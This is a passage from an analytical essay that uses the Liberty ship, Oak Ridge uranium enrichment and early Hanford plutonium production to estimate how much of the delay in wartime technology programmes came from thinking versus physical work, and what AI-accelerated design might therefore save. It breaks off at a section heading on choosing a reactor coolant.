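# How much of the delay in wartime inventions was thinking, and how much was physical work

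## The novelty penalty and how to divide a delay

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain turned several laboratory findings into working products within a few years. American plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the isotope of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the implosion bomb, which squeezes a plutonium core with explosives. Drug companies learned to produce penicillin in bulk. Engineers fitted shells with the proximity fuze, a small radio set that exploded them near an aircraft, and Boeing built the B-29, a long-range bomber with a new engine.

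New technologies such as these took longer to reach volume production than designs that already worked. The novelty penalty is the time a new technology needs to reach useful output, minus the time a proven design with the same priority needs. Useful output is the quantity that serves the product's purpose, which means a steady stream of cargo ships but may mean only a single weapon.

Some of the novelty penalty was time spent working out what to do, and some was time spent on physical work at furnaces, test ranges and building sites. The proportions matter today because a government in a hurry could use AI-directed design, in which AI systems do most of the design, calculation and test planning while people and machines do the physical work. Faster thinking would save only the time a programme spent waiting for it.

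### The Liberty ship as a baseline

The Liberty ship makes a good comparison because its buyers chose it for being old-fashioned. It was a slow steamer that carried about 10,000 tons of cargo, and American yards delivered 2,710. *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf 1990), a history from the American Bureau of Shipping, traces the design to the tramp steamers (cargo ships with no fixed route) that British builders refined during the Depression. In September 1940 a British mission sailed for New York with plans that Joseph L. Thompson & Sons of Sunderland had developed from one such ship, the Dorington Court. On 20 December the mission signed contracts for 60 ships at two yards that did not yet exist, in Richmond, California, and South Portland, Maine. Two weeks later President Roosevelt announced 200 more ships for the United States, and the Maritime Commission, which oversaw merchant shipbuilding,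 settled on nearly the same design.

| | British order ("Ocean" ships) | American programme (Liberty ships) |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 20 December 1940 | Announced 3 January 1941; first contract 14 March 1941 |
| First keel | 14 April 1941 | 30 April 1941 |
| First launch | 16 August 1941 | 27 September 1941 |
| First delivery | 27 October 1941 | 30 December 1941 |
| Order to first delivery | Ten months | Twelve months from the announcement, nine and a half from the first contract |

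These dates are Bourneuf's. The magazine Time also counted ten months from contract to delivery for the first Richmond ship.

Volume came soon afterwards. Bourneuf's monthly figures rise from two Liberty ships in December 1941 to 16 in March 1942, 51 in June and 82 in December. *Record Building*, a news report of July 1942, gives the same figure for June. By the end of July the yards had delivered 205 ships, more than the 200 Roosevelt had originally wanted by the end of the year. Depending on whether 16 or 51 ships a month counts as volume, the yards reached it in the fifteenth or eighteenth month after the announcement. A fair baseline for a proven design is therefore about a year to the first delivery and fifteen to eighteen months to volume.

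The baseline is imperfect. When the mission sailed, no yard had completed a ship to those exact plans, so only the general type was proven. American builders also welded most of the hull where British builders riveted, and welding on that scale was fairly new. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found evidence that part of the yards' rising productivity came from lowering quality. An earlier working paper by Thompson measured that loss of quality at one large yard by the likelihood that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. Some of the novelty penalty therefore appeared only after delivery, when the ships were at sea.

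Yards also differed greatly in speed. A wartime memorandum, *Relative Efficiency of Ship Yards Building Liberty Ships*, compares the nine yards that won contracts between March and May 1941. One group had completed 90 to 100 per cent of its work when another, building the same ship from nearly the same starting date, had completed 54 to 71 per cent. A penalty of a month or two, measured against a single proven programme, could easily be ordinary variation between yards.

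Equal priority is also hard to arrange. Admiral Land, the Commission's chairman, favoured the simple ship for emergency use partly because it would not interfere with the Navy. According to the U.S. Maritime Administration, the finely made gears that faster ships needed were in short supply. The Liberty ship avoided this shortage by using an old type of piston steam engine that didn't need them. A new technology may not have a similar way around a shortage.

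Even so, the ship shows why the penalty is much smaller than a programme's total time. The established American yards were full, so the builders first had to put up new ones. General Machinery Corporation of Ohio signed for the 60 British main engines in January 1941, and delivered the first on 7 July and the last on 1 January 1942. The first Richmond ship needed a very bulky boiler brought 3,000 miles by rail from Schenectady, New York. None of this time was due to novelty. The bomb and bomber programmes also needed concrete, machine tools and freight, as a proven product would have, so novelty can't account for their whole length.

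### Thinking, physical and decision delay

Three kinds of waiting make up the penalty. Thinking delay is time spent waiting for understanding, calculation or design. Physical delay is time spent waiting for tests to run, materials to arrive or plant to be built. Decision delay is time spent waiting for someone to choose, approve or fund an option that was already available. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) makes a similar split, estimating the possible gains from AI separately for cognitive and physical tasks. Wartime programmes also need a category for decisions because committees, budgets and rival agencies held up work that engineers were ready to begin.

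Even the Liberty programme involved all three. The thinking was mostly translating British plans for American factories. British engine builders left many details to workshop habit, so the naval architects had to expand some 80 working plans of the main engine to about 550. Building the yards, engines and boilers was the physical work.

Choosing a usable design that was already available took about eight weeks. Gibbs & Cox, the naval architects working for the British mission, received instructions on 3 December 1940 to release the British drawings to the Maritime Commission. Land had argued in November against building that type for American use because he remembered the glut of useless ships after the previous war. Roosevelt overruled him around Christmas, and the Commission spent most of January weighing an alternative before settling on the British design on about 29 January 1941. Congress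 voted the money on 6 February.

Decision delay in this sense need not be anybody's mistake. Land's worry was reasonable, and so was taking a few weeks to think about 200 ships. The category only means that the project was not waiting for new knowledge or a new building at the time.

The most workable way to classify a delay is by what had to arrive before the next step could start. If engineers spent a month debating a casting while they waited for the foundry to pour it, the month counts as physical delay. If the foundry stood idle because nobody had worked out the casting's shape, the month counts as thinking delay.

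Rework is harder to classify as thinking or physical work. It means rebuilding or modifying plant or products because someone found a fault after construction had begun. The rebuilding is physical, but the fault may have come from a calculation that nobody made, or that nobody could have made without first running the plant. Rework is therefore counted separately in the arithmetic below.

### The critical path

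Adding up the months of thinking in a programme overstates how much time faster thinking could have saved, because many tasks run side by side. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the finishing date. Shortening a task outside that chain does not bring the date forward.

American yards usually installed the main engine and boilers before launching the hull. The first engine left the Ohio works on 7 July 1941, and the first British ship from Richmond was launched on 16 August. A yard that had finished its hull in June would have had to wait for the engine, so faster hull drawings might have saved little time. But the engine makers had needed redrawn plans before they could machine anything, so the six months of engine-building probably include some thinking. Bourneuf does not separate the thinking from the physical work, and few programme histories do.

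The eight weeks spent deciding are open to a similar doubt. Gibbs & Cox were revising the plans for the British order throughout, and the Americans then used the same plans. Some of the drawing work the American programme needed was therefore being done while its managers argued, so the argument may have delayed the programme by less than eight weeks.

Managers can shorten the critical path by overlapping tasks. Work on the ships at Richmond and South Portland began while the yards were still being built, according to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2021). The critical path can also move. After the later expansion of the yards, steel and engines were likely to limit output in 1943, according to the same blog. An extra slipway was therefore much more useful in early 1941 than two years later.

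The question for each wartime programme is therefore how much sooner the first useful output would have come if thinking had taken no time. Answering it means listing the tasks and what each one depended on, setting all thinking time to zero, and working out the new finishing date. The difference between the two dates is the most time that faster thinking alone could have saved. It can equal the total thinking time only if all the thinking lay on the critical path and no other chain of tasks was nearly as long.

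An engineer who reasons instantly still cannot tell how an unfamiliar alloy behaves until somebody has measured it. Assuming instant thought therefore removes the weeks of calculation after a measurement, but not the measurement itself. If it removed measurements too, the answer would always be that a clever enough team could have skipped every experiment, which is probably false and impossible to check.

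The answers will be estimates, because documents usually record when a task ended but only sometimes who was waiting for it, and participants who wrote afterwards already knew which ideas had worked. A range usually reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure.

### Why testing belongs to two categories

Much of the work on a new technology is testing, and testing mixes thought with physical labour. A test round is one cycle of designing, building, running and interpreting a test before the next can begin. The time that testing takes is

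testing time = number of successive test rounds × length of a round.

Better thinking can cut the number of rounds. A good theory rules out designs that would have failed, better-planned measurements get more out of each trial, and a reliable calculation can replace a trial. Better thinking shortens each round much less. Design and interpretation can go faster, but someone still has to cast the part, grow the mould or fly the aircraft, and those steps usually take up most of the round.

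Only tests that must be run one after another count as separate rounds. A team with enough equipment can run ten tests in the same week as a single round, but not if the result of one test determines what the next should be. Trammell's essay for the research institute Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. They must find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and adding engineers cannot remove the time that those steps take in sequence. Trammell allows one exception, a simulator accurate enough for the engineers to test many changes at once. Much of what fast thinking could do for a hardware programme depends on whether such a simulator is possible, which in turn depends on how well people already understand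 the physics or the biology.

The Maritime Commission's January debate shows the two factors separately. Starting from an unbuilt tanker design, its staff designed an alternative hull in about four days, with straighter lines so that fewer plates would need heating and bending. At a meeting on 8 January, most of the shipbuilders and officials preferred it because they thought it would be easier to build. William F. Gibbs of Gibbs & Cox warned that the new hull would add delay. Admiral Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, eventually chose the British design. The extra bending was manageable, the British plans were already in preparation, and there had been no time to test a model of the new hull in a tank, so its behaviour at sea was unknown.

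So the outline of a design had taken days, but it still needed a round of tests and a full set of working drawings. The British hull had been tested in the 1930s, when builders and the National Physical Laboratory ran models of tramp ships through tanks to find shapes that needed less power. A design is proven largely because somebody has already tested it, and the novelty penalty for a new one includes the time needed to test it during the war.

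### Amdahl's law and an invented example

The arithmetic for partial speed-ups comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors to a computer has limited value, because some of the work has to go through in sequence. The rule that now carries his name is that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. As a formula:

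speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part being accelerated, S is how many times faster that part becomes, and the speed-up is the old total time divided by the new one. As S grows without limit, f/S approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − f). Accelerating a part that took 30 per cent of the time can therefore never make the whole more than about 1.4 times faster. Duraisamy uses the same figure for commercial aviation in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guessing that AI can address perhaps 30 per cent of what slows the industry down. Prototypes, flight tests, regulators and production lines account for much of the rest.

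The formula assumes that the split between the two parts is fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer design, lists this among the assumptions that modern machines no longer satisfy, and Duraisamy concedes that sufficiently capable AI might change the proportions in science too. In a hardware programme, the split would most likely change because the number of test rounds changed, so the example below treats test rounds separately.

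*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to office and research work done with AI, but there the part that is hard to speed up is human thought about unfamiliar problems, while AI agents handle the routine work. (The paper's "novelty fraction" is the share of a task that needs such thought, which is different from the novelty penalty.) If that is right, S would be lowest on the problems that make a technology new. The example assumes a high S, so it leans towards optimism.

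Suppose that a novel product takes 36 months to reach useful output and a proven one takes 14 months, a little less than the Liberty ship took to reach volume production. The novelty penalty is then 22 months. Thinking takes eight of those months, eight one-month test rounds take another eight, rework takes four and late decisions take two. All the tasks run one after another, so every month is on the critical path.

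| Months | As it happened | Thinking ten times faster | Thinking ten times faster and half the test rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that a proven product also needs | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Thinking | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Test rounds | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Rework | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Decisions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 28.8 | 24.8 |
| Novelty penalty | 22 | 14.8 | 10.8 |

With thinking ten times faster, f is 8/36, or about 0.22, and S is 10. The speed-up is 1.25, so the programme finishes in 28.8 months. This saves 7.2 months, which is 20 per cent of the total and 33 per cent of the penalty. If better thinking also halves the number of test rounds, the saving rises to 11.2 months, or 31 per cent of the total and 51 per cent of the penalty. A reader who sees only one of the two percentages can be misled, so any claim about time saved should include its denominator.

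Making the thinking a hundred times faster instead of ten times saves only another 0.7 of a month, whereas four fewer test rounds save four months. Past a certain point, then, better thinking matters far more than faster thinking, because it reduces the number of test rounds. If good analysis had also caught every fault before construction began, the four months of rework would go too, and the total saving would reach 15.2 months, or 69 per cent of the penalty. That is a generous upper limit, because some faults only appear when a plant runs.

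Two of the example's simplifications have opposite effects on the estimated time saved. Proven products also need some thinking, as the 550 engine drawings show, so AI-directed design might shorten the 14 months that the table leaves unchanged. But real programmes usually do several tasks at once. If builders had been putting up a plant during the eight months of thinking, and the plant took five months and had to be ready before testing could start, thinking ten times faster would have saved three months instead of 7.2. If a history records the eight months of design but not what the builders were doing meanwhile, readers can't tell which figure is right.

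## Enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, 1942 to 1945

Los Alamos settled the design of the uranium bomb in about February 1945, months before there was enough uranium to build it. By early May the laboratory had everything ready except the uranium. Its metalworkers finished the last uranium parts in late July, and an American crew dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. The wait for uranium therefore lasted about three months, or about five if counted from February.

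The people in charge expected this. General Leslie Groves was the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. On 30 December 1944 he told the Army's chief of staff that the first uranium bomb should be ready about 1 August 1945.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the uranium bomb conceptually quite simple but describes the work of supplying its uranium as larger than any earlier industrial project. Supplying the uranium was difficult because only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope the bomb needed, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions. Oak Ridge had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight, a process called enrichment.

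The Manhattan Project spent more where the work was harder. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives costs to the end of 1945 for the three enrichment plants, code-named K-25, Y-12 and S-50, that add up to just over $1 billion of a total of about $1.9 billion. Los Alamos took 4 per cent. The time needed to build and run the enrichment plants determined how soon the uranium bomb could be ready.

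### Three rival methods

In the spring of 1942 a committee of scientists was considering four ways to make bomb material. Three enriched uranium, by gaseous diffusion, centrifuge or electromagnets, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor. On 23 May the committee recommended pushing all four towards full production. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, the committee could not pick a front-runner and had plenty of money.

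Building several plants at once was a sensible way to avoid a thinking delay. Finding the best method first would have taken months of research, and the programme would have stood still meanwhile. The committee instead spent money on several plants and learned from them which method was best.

The Army's first commander of the project delayed the decision to buy the Tennessee site that summer while he studied it further, although the scientists pressed him to buy at once. Groves took over on 17 September and moved to acquire it within two days. The hesitation probably caused little delay overall, because the builders did not break ground for the first uranium plant until February 1943 and its design was still changing in March.

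In November the committee overseeing the project cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration. It decided to build full-scale plants for the remaining methods without first testing them in small pilot plants. This saved a round of testing, and the committee accepted that faults would appear in the full-scale plants instead.

A review led by Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then put gaseous diffusion first and advised building only a small electromagnetic plant. James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior advisers, disagreed because a diffusion plant would produce nothing until all of it was running, whereas the electromagnetic method might, if all went well, supply a bomb in 1944. The two sides compromised, and President Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December 1942. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's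 wartime research, had told him that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 and unlikely before then.

The uranium was ready in late July 1945, about a month after Bush's window ended and about seven months after it began. That is a good result for three untried methods, though Bush had already allowed for their novelty.

A much longer decision delay came before 1942. Ord describes the early American effort as stuck for three years in a badly run committee with few resources. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The delay held up plutonium as much as uranium. The estimates below exclude this delay because they start with the plants.

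With a better designer, the cancelled centrifuge project might have found a way to enrich uranium with far less plant. Ord points out that small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work after the war with fairly minor changes, and that the method proved about 50 times more efficient than the others. He thinks the wartime teams had committed to a basic design too early and only adjusted its details. But the post-war teams took several years, and they too had to build machines and spin them until they broke. Nobody can say whether better thinking in 1942 would have produced a working centrifuge factory by 1945, so the monthly estimates leave this possibility out.

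### K-25 and its missing barrier

At K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, pumps pushed a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which let the lighter molecules through slightly more readily. The barriers needed very fine, even holes and had to survive the corrosive gas, and factories had to make them in enormous quantities.

Columbia University had been working on diffusion under a government contract since July 1941. The stages in its first small test plant were less efficient than the theory suggested, and by November 1942 the group had still not produced any enriched uranium. According to Gosling, there was serious doubt that a reliable barrier could be ready in sufficient quantity before the war ended. The project still approved the full plant.

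Work began on the K-25 powerhouse in June 1943 and on the main building, which was U-shaped and half a mile long, in September. The barrier was the one part that nobody could yet make well enough. The other unfamiliar parts also gave trouble, but manufacturers solved those problems in time. One pump maker withdrew and two more refused the job before Allis-Chalmers, a machinery company, agreed to build a factory for pumps whose design was still uncertain. Chrysler worked out how to line the large gas vessels after the Columbia laboratory had failed.

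In late summer 1943 the planners dropped the most troublesome upper part of K-25 and decided that the plant would only partly enrich the uranium, leaving Y-12 to finish the enrichment.

A factory in Decatur, Illinois, was preparing to make the barrier that Columbia had developed, but too little of its trial output met the specification. In January 1944 Groves abandoned that barrier for a newer type from Kellex, the engineering firm designing K-25, and had the factory refitted to make it. Harold Urey, the chemist who led the Columbia laboratory, opposed the change. By then construction of K-25 was well under way, but its most important component still existed only in the laboratory.

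The change did not bring quick results. By mid-1944, according to Gosling, even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it. K-25 received its first uranium gas in January 1945 and began supplying Y-12 with partly enriched material in March.

Groves saved months by building K-25 before he had a barrier. If he had waited for the January 1944 decision, the powerhouse would have started seven months later and the main building four months later, and K-25 might have contributed nothing to the first bomb. But the plant, which had cost $512 million by the end of 1945, would have been worthless if the new barrier had failed too.

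A plant of a familiar type, begun in September 1943 with the same priority, might have started up in nine to twelve months, between June and September 1944. K-25 started in January 1945, so the barrier probably delayed the plant by four to seven months. This estimate relies on a hypothetical plant, and a familiar plant of that size might easily have run late too.

Most of those months look like physical delay. The researchers had to make a sample, expose it to the gas, measure the result and try again, because they could not predict from theory which sample would last. Manufacturing was a further problem, since a material that worked in a small piece often failed when a factory made it in bulk. Better reasoning might have led to the Kellex type sooner, with fewer rounds of testing. A fair guess is one or two months of thinking delay and three to five of physical delay.

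### Y-12 and its magnets

Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, used magnets to bend streams of electrically charged uranium so that the lighter and heavier atoms landed in different collectors. Ernest Lawrence of the University of California had developed the method from his own laboratory equipment, and it was the furthest along of the three. The machines stood in large ovals called racetracks. Alpha racetracks did the first stage of enrichment, and Beta racetracks finished it.

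On 14 January 1943 Groves told the contractors that he wanted the first racetrack running by 1 July. Gosling describes Groves's demands as little short of shocking, since the tank design was still changing. The contractors broke ground on 18 February. A month later they settled the main design and added the Beta stage.

Gosling writes that draughtsmen soon could not produce blueprints fast enough to keep up with construction. This is the clearest sign at Oak Ridge that physical work waited for design work. It is impossible to say how much time this added, because the builders were also short of skilled workers and equipment and might have waited for those anyway.

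Copper was scarce, and the magnet windings needed so much of it that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the United States Treasury to use instead. As a result, no plant waited for copper, which could have been a long physical delay. Vacuum tubes, generators and regulators were also scarce but had no such substitute, and Gosling judged those shortages the most serious threat to Groves's deadline.

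When trials of the first Alpha track began in October 1943, tanks leaked and the magnets pulled them out of line. Welds and circuits failed, and the new operators often made mistakes. The worst fault was rust and sediment in the cooling oil, which short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves arrived on 15 December, shut the track down and sent the coils back to their maker, Allis-Chalmers, for cleaning.

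The second track started in mid-January 1944 and did little better. By the end of February it had produced about 200 grams of partly enriched uranium, enough to send samples to Los Alamos and start the first Beta track. The first four Alpha tracks did not run together until April, four months late by Gosling's count. The Beta building opened in March, but its equipment performed so poorly that engineers had to redesign it completely.

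The rework took three months, counting from the October trials to the start of the second track, or four by Gosling's figure. Gosling blames the lack of a pilot plant, but skipping it may still have been quicker, because a pilot plant would also have taken months to build and the first full track would probably have had to wait for its results.

Faster thinking would have helped only a little with this. A careful review of the oil system might have caught the rust, an ordinary engineering problem. The leaks, bad welds and operators' mistakes would have been harder to predict at a desk, especially all at once. Performance improved with experience. Atomic Archive's *Progress at Oak Ridge* credits better maintenance and refinements in the chemistry for the tracks' growing reliability in the winter of 1944–45, when nine Alpha and three Beta tracks were running but still below their design output.

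### The July 1943 warning

In July 1943, while the first racetracks were being built, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times more uranium than earlier estimates had indicated. This was the second large increase in a year. In the autumn of 1942, theorists under Oppenheimer at Berkeley had concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much as people had thought six months earlier.

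Lawrence responded by lobbying for more racetracks and for machines that could run several beams at once. Groves built the first four tracks as planned and allowed the improved machines in the fifth. He then agreed to a new set of buildings that in effect doubled Y-12. Atomic Archive's *Warning From Los Alamos* records that he reported the expansion to the committee overseeing the project on 9 September. He suspected that Los Alamos might later lower its estimate again.

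The delay caused by the original mistake counts as thinking, because the planners had misunderstood what was needed. The mistake also led to more physical work, since Oak Ridge now needed four more Alpha tracks and a second Beta building. If the planners had known the right figure when Groves set the schedule in January 1943, they could have ordered the larger plant about eight months earlier. Measured from March, when the contractors settled the design, the delay is about six months.

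Faster arithmetic alone would not have corrected the error. The theorists at Berkeley were working from inconsistent experimental results, and the best measurements required enriched uranium, which hardly existed until Y-12 began to make it. Some of the uncertainty about how large Y-12 needed to be therefore could not be resolved until the plant was running.

Ordering more tracks earlier might not have produced much more uranium. The contractors were already short of skilled labour and electrical equipment, and more tracks would have needed both. If the manufacturers had made the extra magnets before the first failures, those magnets would also have had the same faults. The warning therefore delayed the first bomb by two months at most, and possibly not at all.

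### S-50, a method already at hand

The third plant used liquid thermal diffusion, which separates the isotopes in tall columns with one hot wall and one cold wall. The physicist Philip Abelson started working on it in 1940 and moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941. By December 1942 his pilot plant in Washington had run for two weeks without interruption. The only moving parts were water pumps.

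The Manhattan Project knew about this work and repeatedly declined to use it. Bush and Conant heard of it in the summer of 1942 and thought it would take too long to make a major contribution. Roosevelt had also ordered, on Bush's advice, that the Navy be kept out of the project. Groves visited the pilot plant in September 1942 and thought the Navy was not pursuing the work urgently enough.

In early 1943 a committee of the project's scientists properly studied what it would take to enrich uranium to bomb quality by thermal diffusion alone. They estimated that it would need a plant of more than 20,000 columns, which would take 18 months to build and another 600 days to reach full production, so no uranium would come out before 1946. On that basis they were right to reject it. Eger Murphree, an engineer on the committee, suggested a smaller plant that would only start the enrichment and replace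 the lower part of K-25, but the committee rejected that too.

The idea then went unused for over a year, although the project adopted a very similar one in the meantime. In late summer 1943, the planners decided that K-25 would partly enrich the uranium and Y-12 would finish the enrichment. Ord writes that the project realised very late in the war that the methods suited different stages of enrichment and could run in series. That is true of thermal diffusion, but the link between K-25 and Y-12 was already planned in 1943. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* makes the opposite error and describes all three plants as designed to work together from the start.

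Secrecy between the Army and the Navy helped hide the option. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Abelson recalled being told to go to the balcony of a Washington theatre one evening with a one-page summary of his work. Captain William Parsons, head of the ordnance division at Los Alamos, met him there. Gosling says Groves was not up to date on the Navy's progress when Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944.

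By then Y-12 was having problems and K-25 still had no satisfactory barrier. In his letter Oppenheimer proposed using the Navy's method to give Y-12 slightly enriched feed. He thought this could raise Y-12's output by 30 to 40 per cent many months before K-25 was due to start. A review committee visited the Navy's new plant in Philadelphia on 1 June and judged that the idea was sound in principle but his figures were optimistic. Groves approved a full plant on 24 June, eight weeks after the letter.

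The building went quickly because S-50 copied the Philadelphia plant 21 times over, so there was little left to design. Even so, 21 firms turned down the job of making the columns, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant*. The contractor broke ground on 9 July and had the first group of columns running on 16 September, 69 days later. (Gosling starts the contractor's ninety-day deadline on 27 September. That must be a slip, probably for June, since part of the plant was already working by then.)

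The same museum also says that the contractor completed S-50 in 69 days, but by then only the first group was ready and about a third of the plant was finished. Leaking pipes then held back production for months. S-50 made 10.5 pounds of slightly enriched material in October 1944. It did not have all 21 groups running until March 1945, and it made more than 12,000 pounds that June. The haste also contributed to two deaths in September 1944, when a cylinder of uranium compound exploded at the Philadelphia plant where soldiers and civilians were training for S-50.

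S-50 is the clearest decision delay at Oak Ridge. Murphree had proposed a version of using thermal diffusion as the first step of a longer process in early 1943, and by that autumn the project was planning to use K-25 in the same way, so the lack of an idea doesn't explain the delay. The project lacked someone who had read both sets of reports and had the standing to raise the matter with Groves. Approval of S-50 came about sixteen months after Murphree's proposal and about ten months after the change in K-25's role.

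Groves testified after the war that Oppenheimer had called the oversight a terrible scientific blunder. Groves agreed, and he said it was one of his biggest regrets about the project. He wrote that if he had appreciated what thermal diffusion could do, he would have started much sooner, spent more time on the design and built a bigger and better plant. He thought this would have had an appreciable effect on output in June and July 1945.

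Money cannot explain the hesitation. Wellerstein's figures put S-50 at $15.7 million, about 3 per cent of the cost of K-25.

### What an earlier choice could have gained

S-50 advanced the uranium bomb by about a week, according to the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls congressional testimony that the plant had shortened the war by seven days.

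A decision in late 1943 might realistically have had S-50 in full operation by the autumn of 1944, about six months sooner than it was. Even a plant approved in early 1943 would have had nothing to feed until April 1944, when the first four Alpha tracks began running together. It would also have needed steam, which S-50 drew from the K-25 powerhouse, and that was still not quite complete in the middle of 1944. S-50 also copied the design of the Navy's Philadelphia plant, which the Navy authorised only in November 1943.

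Oppenheimer's estimate allows a rough calculation of what that would have been worth. Suppose that Y-12 gathered the uranium for the first bomb over twelve months and that its output rose steadily from nothing. The total made by any date then grows with the square of the time elapsed. If slightly enriched feed had raised output by a factor *b* throughout, the time needed would have been

12 / √*b* months.

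With *b* between 1.3 and 1.4, the twelve months fall to between 10.1 and 10.5, saving about one and a half to two months. If output had been level all year, the saving would have been around three months. The smaller saving is more realistic because Y-12 made most of its uranium late in the year.

Even the smaller figure is probably too high, because S-50 could not have fed Y-12 for all twelve months, Oppenheimer's percentages were optimistic, and K-25 began supplying richer feed in March 1945. An earlier S-50 might therefore have advanced the bomb by two weeks to two months.

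### The delays in months

For each delay, the table estimates the time lost at the plant itself and how much sooner the uranium for the first bomb might have been ready without that delay. Most of the figures are judgements based on the dates above, and someone who knew the plants better might change any of them by a month or more.

| Delay | Category | Time lost at the plant (months) | Time lost to the first bomb (months) |
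|---|---|---|---|
| K-25: working out a usable barrier | Thinking | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| K-25: testing the barrier and making it in bulk | Physical | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Y-12: magnet failures and other faults at start-up | Rework | 3–4 | 1–3 |
| Y-12: planning for too little material until July 1943 | Thinking | 6–8 | 0–2 |
| S-50: late approval | Decision | 10–16 | 0.5–2 |
| S-50: leaks after start-up | Rework | 2–6 | 0–0.5 |

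Estimates of the delay from leaks at the S-50 plant vary with the deadline used. Groves told his superiors that the plant would be operating by 1 January 1945, and it missed that date by about two months. It missed the ninety-day deadline he gave the contractor by nearly six months.

The delay in approving S-50 was the longest, but it set the bomb back comparatively little, because S-50 supplied feed to Y-12 and was of no use until Y-12 could run. The start-up faults at Y-12 caused a much shorter delay but may have set the bomb back more, because all the uranium for the bomb had to pass through Y-12.

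The low figures in the last column add up to two and a half months, and the high ones to ten and a half. The high figures cannot all be right, because the rest of the bomb was not ready until early May 1945, and uranium delivered more than about three months earlier than it was would have had to wait for the other parts. The limit might be nearer five months, because Los Alamos had less reason to hurry those parts while it knew the uranium would not arrive before the summer. But the implosion bomb was also taking up much of the laboratory's effort by then, so it is unclear how much faster work on the uranium bomb could have gone.

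The total novelty penalty was larger than these delays. It took 31 months to get from Roosevelt's approval to the last uranium parts, while Liberty ships took 15 to 18 months to reach volume production, which gives a penalty of 13 to 16 months. This estimate is probably too high, because even a proven plant on the scale of K-25 would have taken longer to build than a shipyard. Subtracting the 2.5 to 5 months of delay leaves roughly 8 to 13 months. Most of that time was spent making equipment that no factory had made before, then running the plants long enough to collect the uranium. This work was largely physical, and faster design could have shortened it only where it led to simpler or more productive machines.

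## Producing plutonium at Hanford, 1943 to 1945

Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two, and Hanford did not need enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge. But plutonium hardly exists in nature, so the plant had to make it. A reactor, then called a pile, does this by running a chain reaction in ordinary uranium. Some of the neutrons the reaction releases turn uranium-238 into plutonium. At Hanford, workers pushed the used fuel out of the reactor, stored it for some weeks while much of its radioactivity died away, and dissolved it to extract the plutonium.

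The world's first reactor, built by Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago, ran on 2 December 1942, less than four weeks before President Roosevelt approved the programme. It produced half a watt, according to Pitt in *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2*. Each Hanford reactor had to produce 250 million watts.

### From site to first delivery

The chemical company DuPont designed and built the plant for the Army, with advice from the Chicago scientists.

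| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 December 1942 | An Army officer and two DuPont engineers leave to look for a site |
| Late February 1943 | DuPont chooses water to cool the reactors |
| March 1943 | Construction begins at Hanford |
| 27 August 1943 | Crews break ground for the water plant of the first reactor, B |
| 4 November 1943 | A small test reactor starts up at Oak Ridge |
| February 1944 | Work begins on B Reactor itself |
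| Mid-August 1944 | B Reactor is complete |
| 13 September 1944 | Fuel loading begins |
| 26 September 1944 | B Reactor starts up |
| 25 December 1944 | The first used fuel comes out |
| 2 February 1945 | The first plutonium reaches Los Alamos |
| 31 March 1945 | The Army declares construction complete |
| May 1945 | Plutonium begins to arrive in quantity |

Most of these dates come from Gosling. The completion date of B Reactor comes from *Hanford Reactors*, a history by the Energy Department's information office (OSTI), and the start and end dates of construction come from the Army's record, *Manhattan District* (1946). Other accounts differ on when construction of the reactor started. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives 7 June 1943, and the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) gives October. These dates probably refer to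 different stages of the work.

Many of the early steps overlapped. DuPont was very reluctant to take the job, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, but it started work on the basis of an informal letter and settled the formal terms about nine months later. Buyers ordered structural and stainless steel as soon as a design was far enough along, stored it until the builders needed it, and split orders among several suppliers.

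DuPont began planning the extraction buildings before the chemists had settled how to extract plutonium. An engineer quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Producing Plutonium* recalled a design with about forty identical cells, with standard connections for liquids, steam and electricity, that could house almost any process. The later concentration step had separate buildings. When the pilot plant at Oak Ridge showed that the chosen chemical, bismuth phosphate, did not suit that step, Hanford adopted another.

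The last steps in the table could not overlap. The reactor needed fuel before it could start, the fuel had to stay in the reactor for weeks, and the chemists could not extract plutonium until the fuel came out and cooled.

### Choosing a coolant

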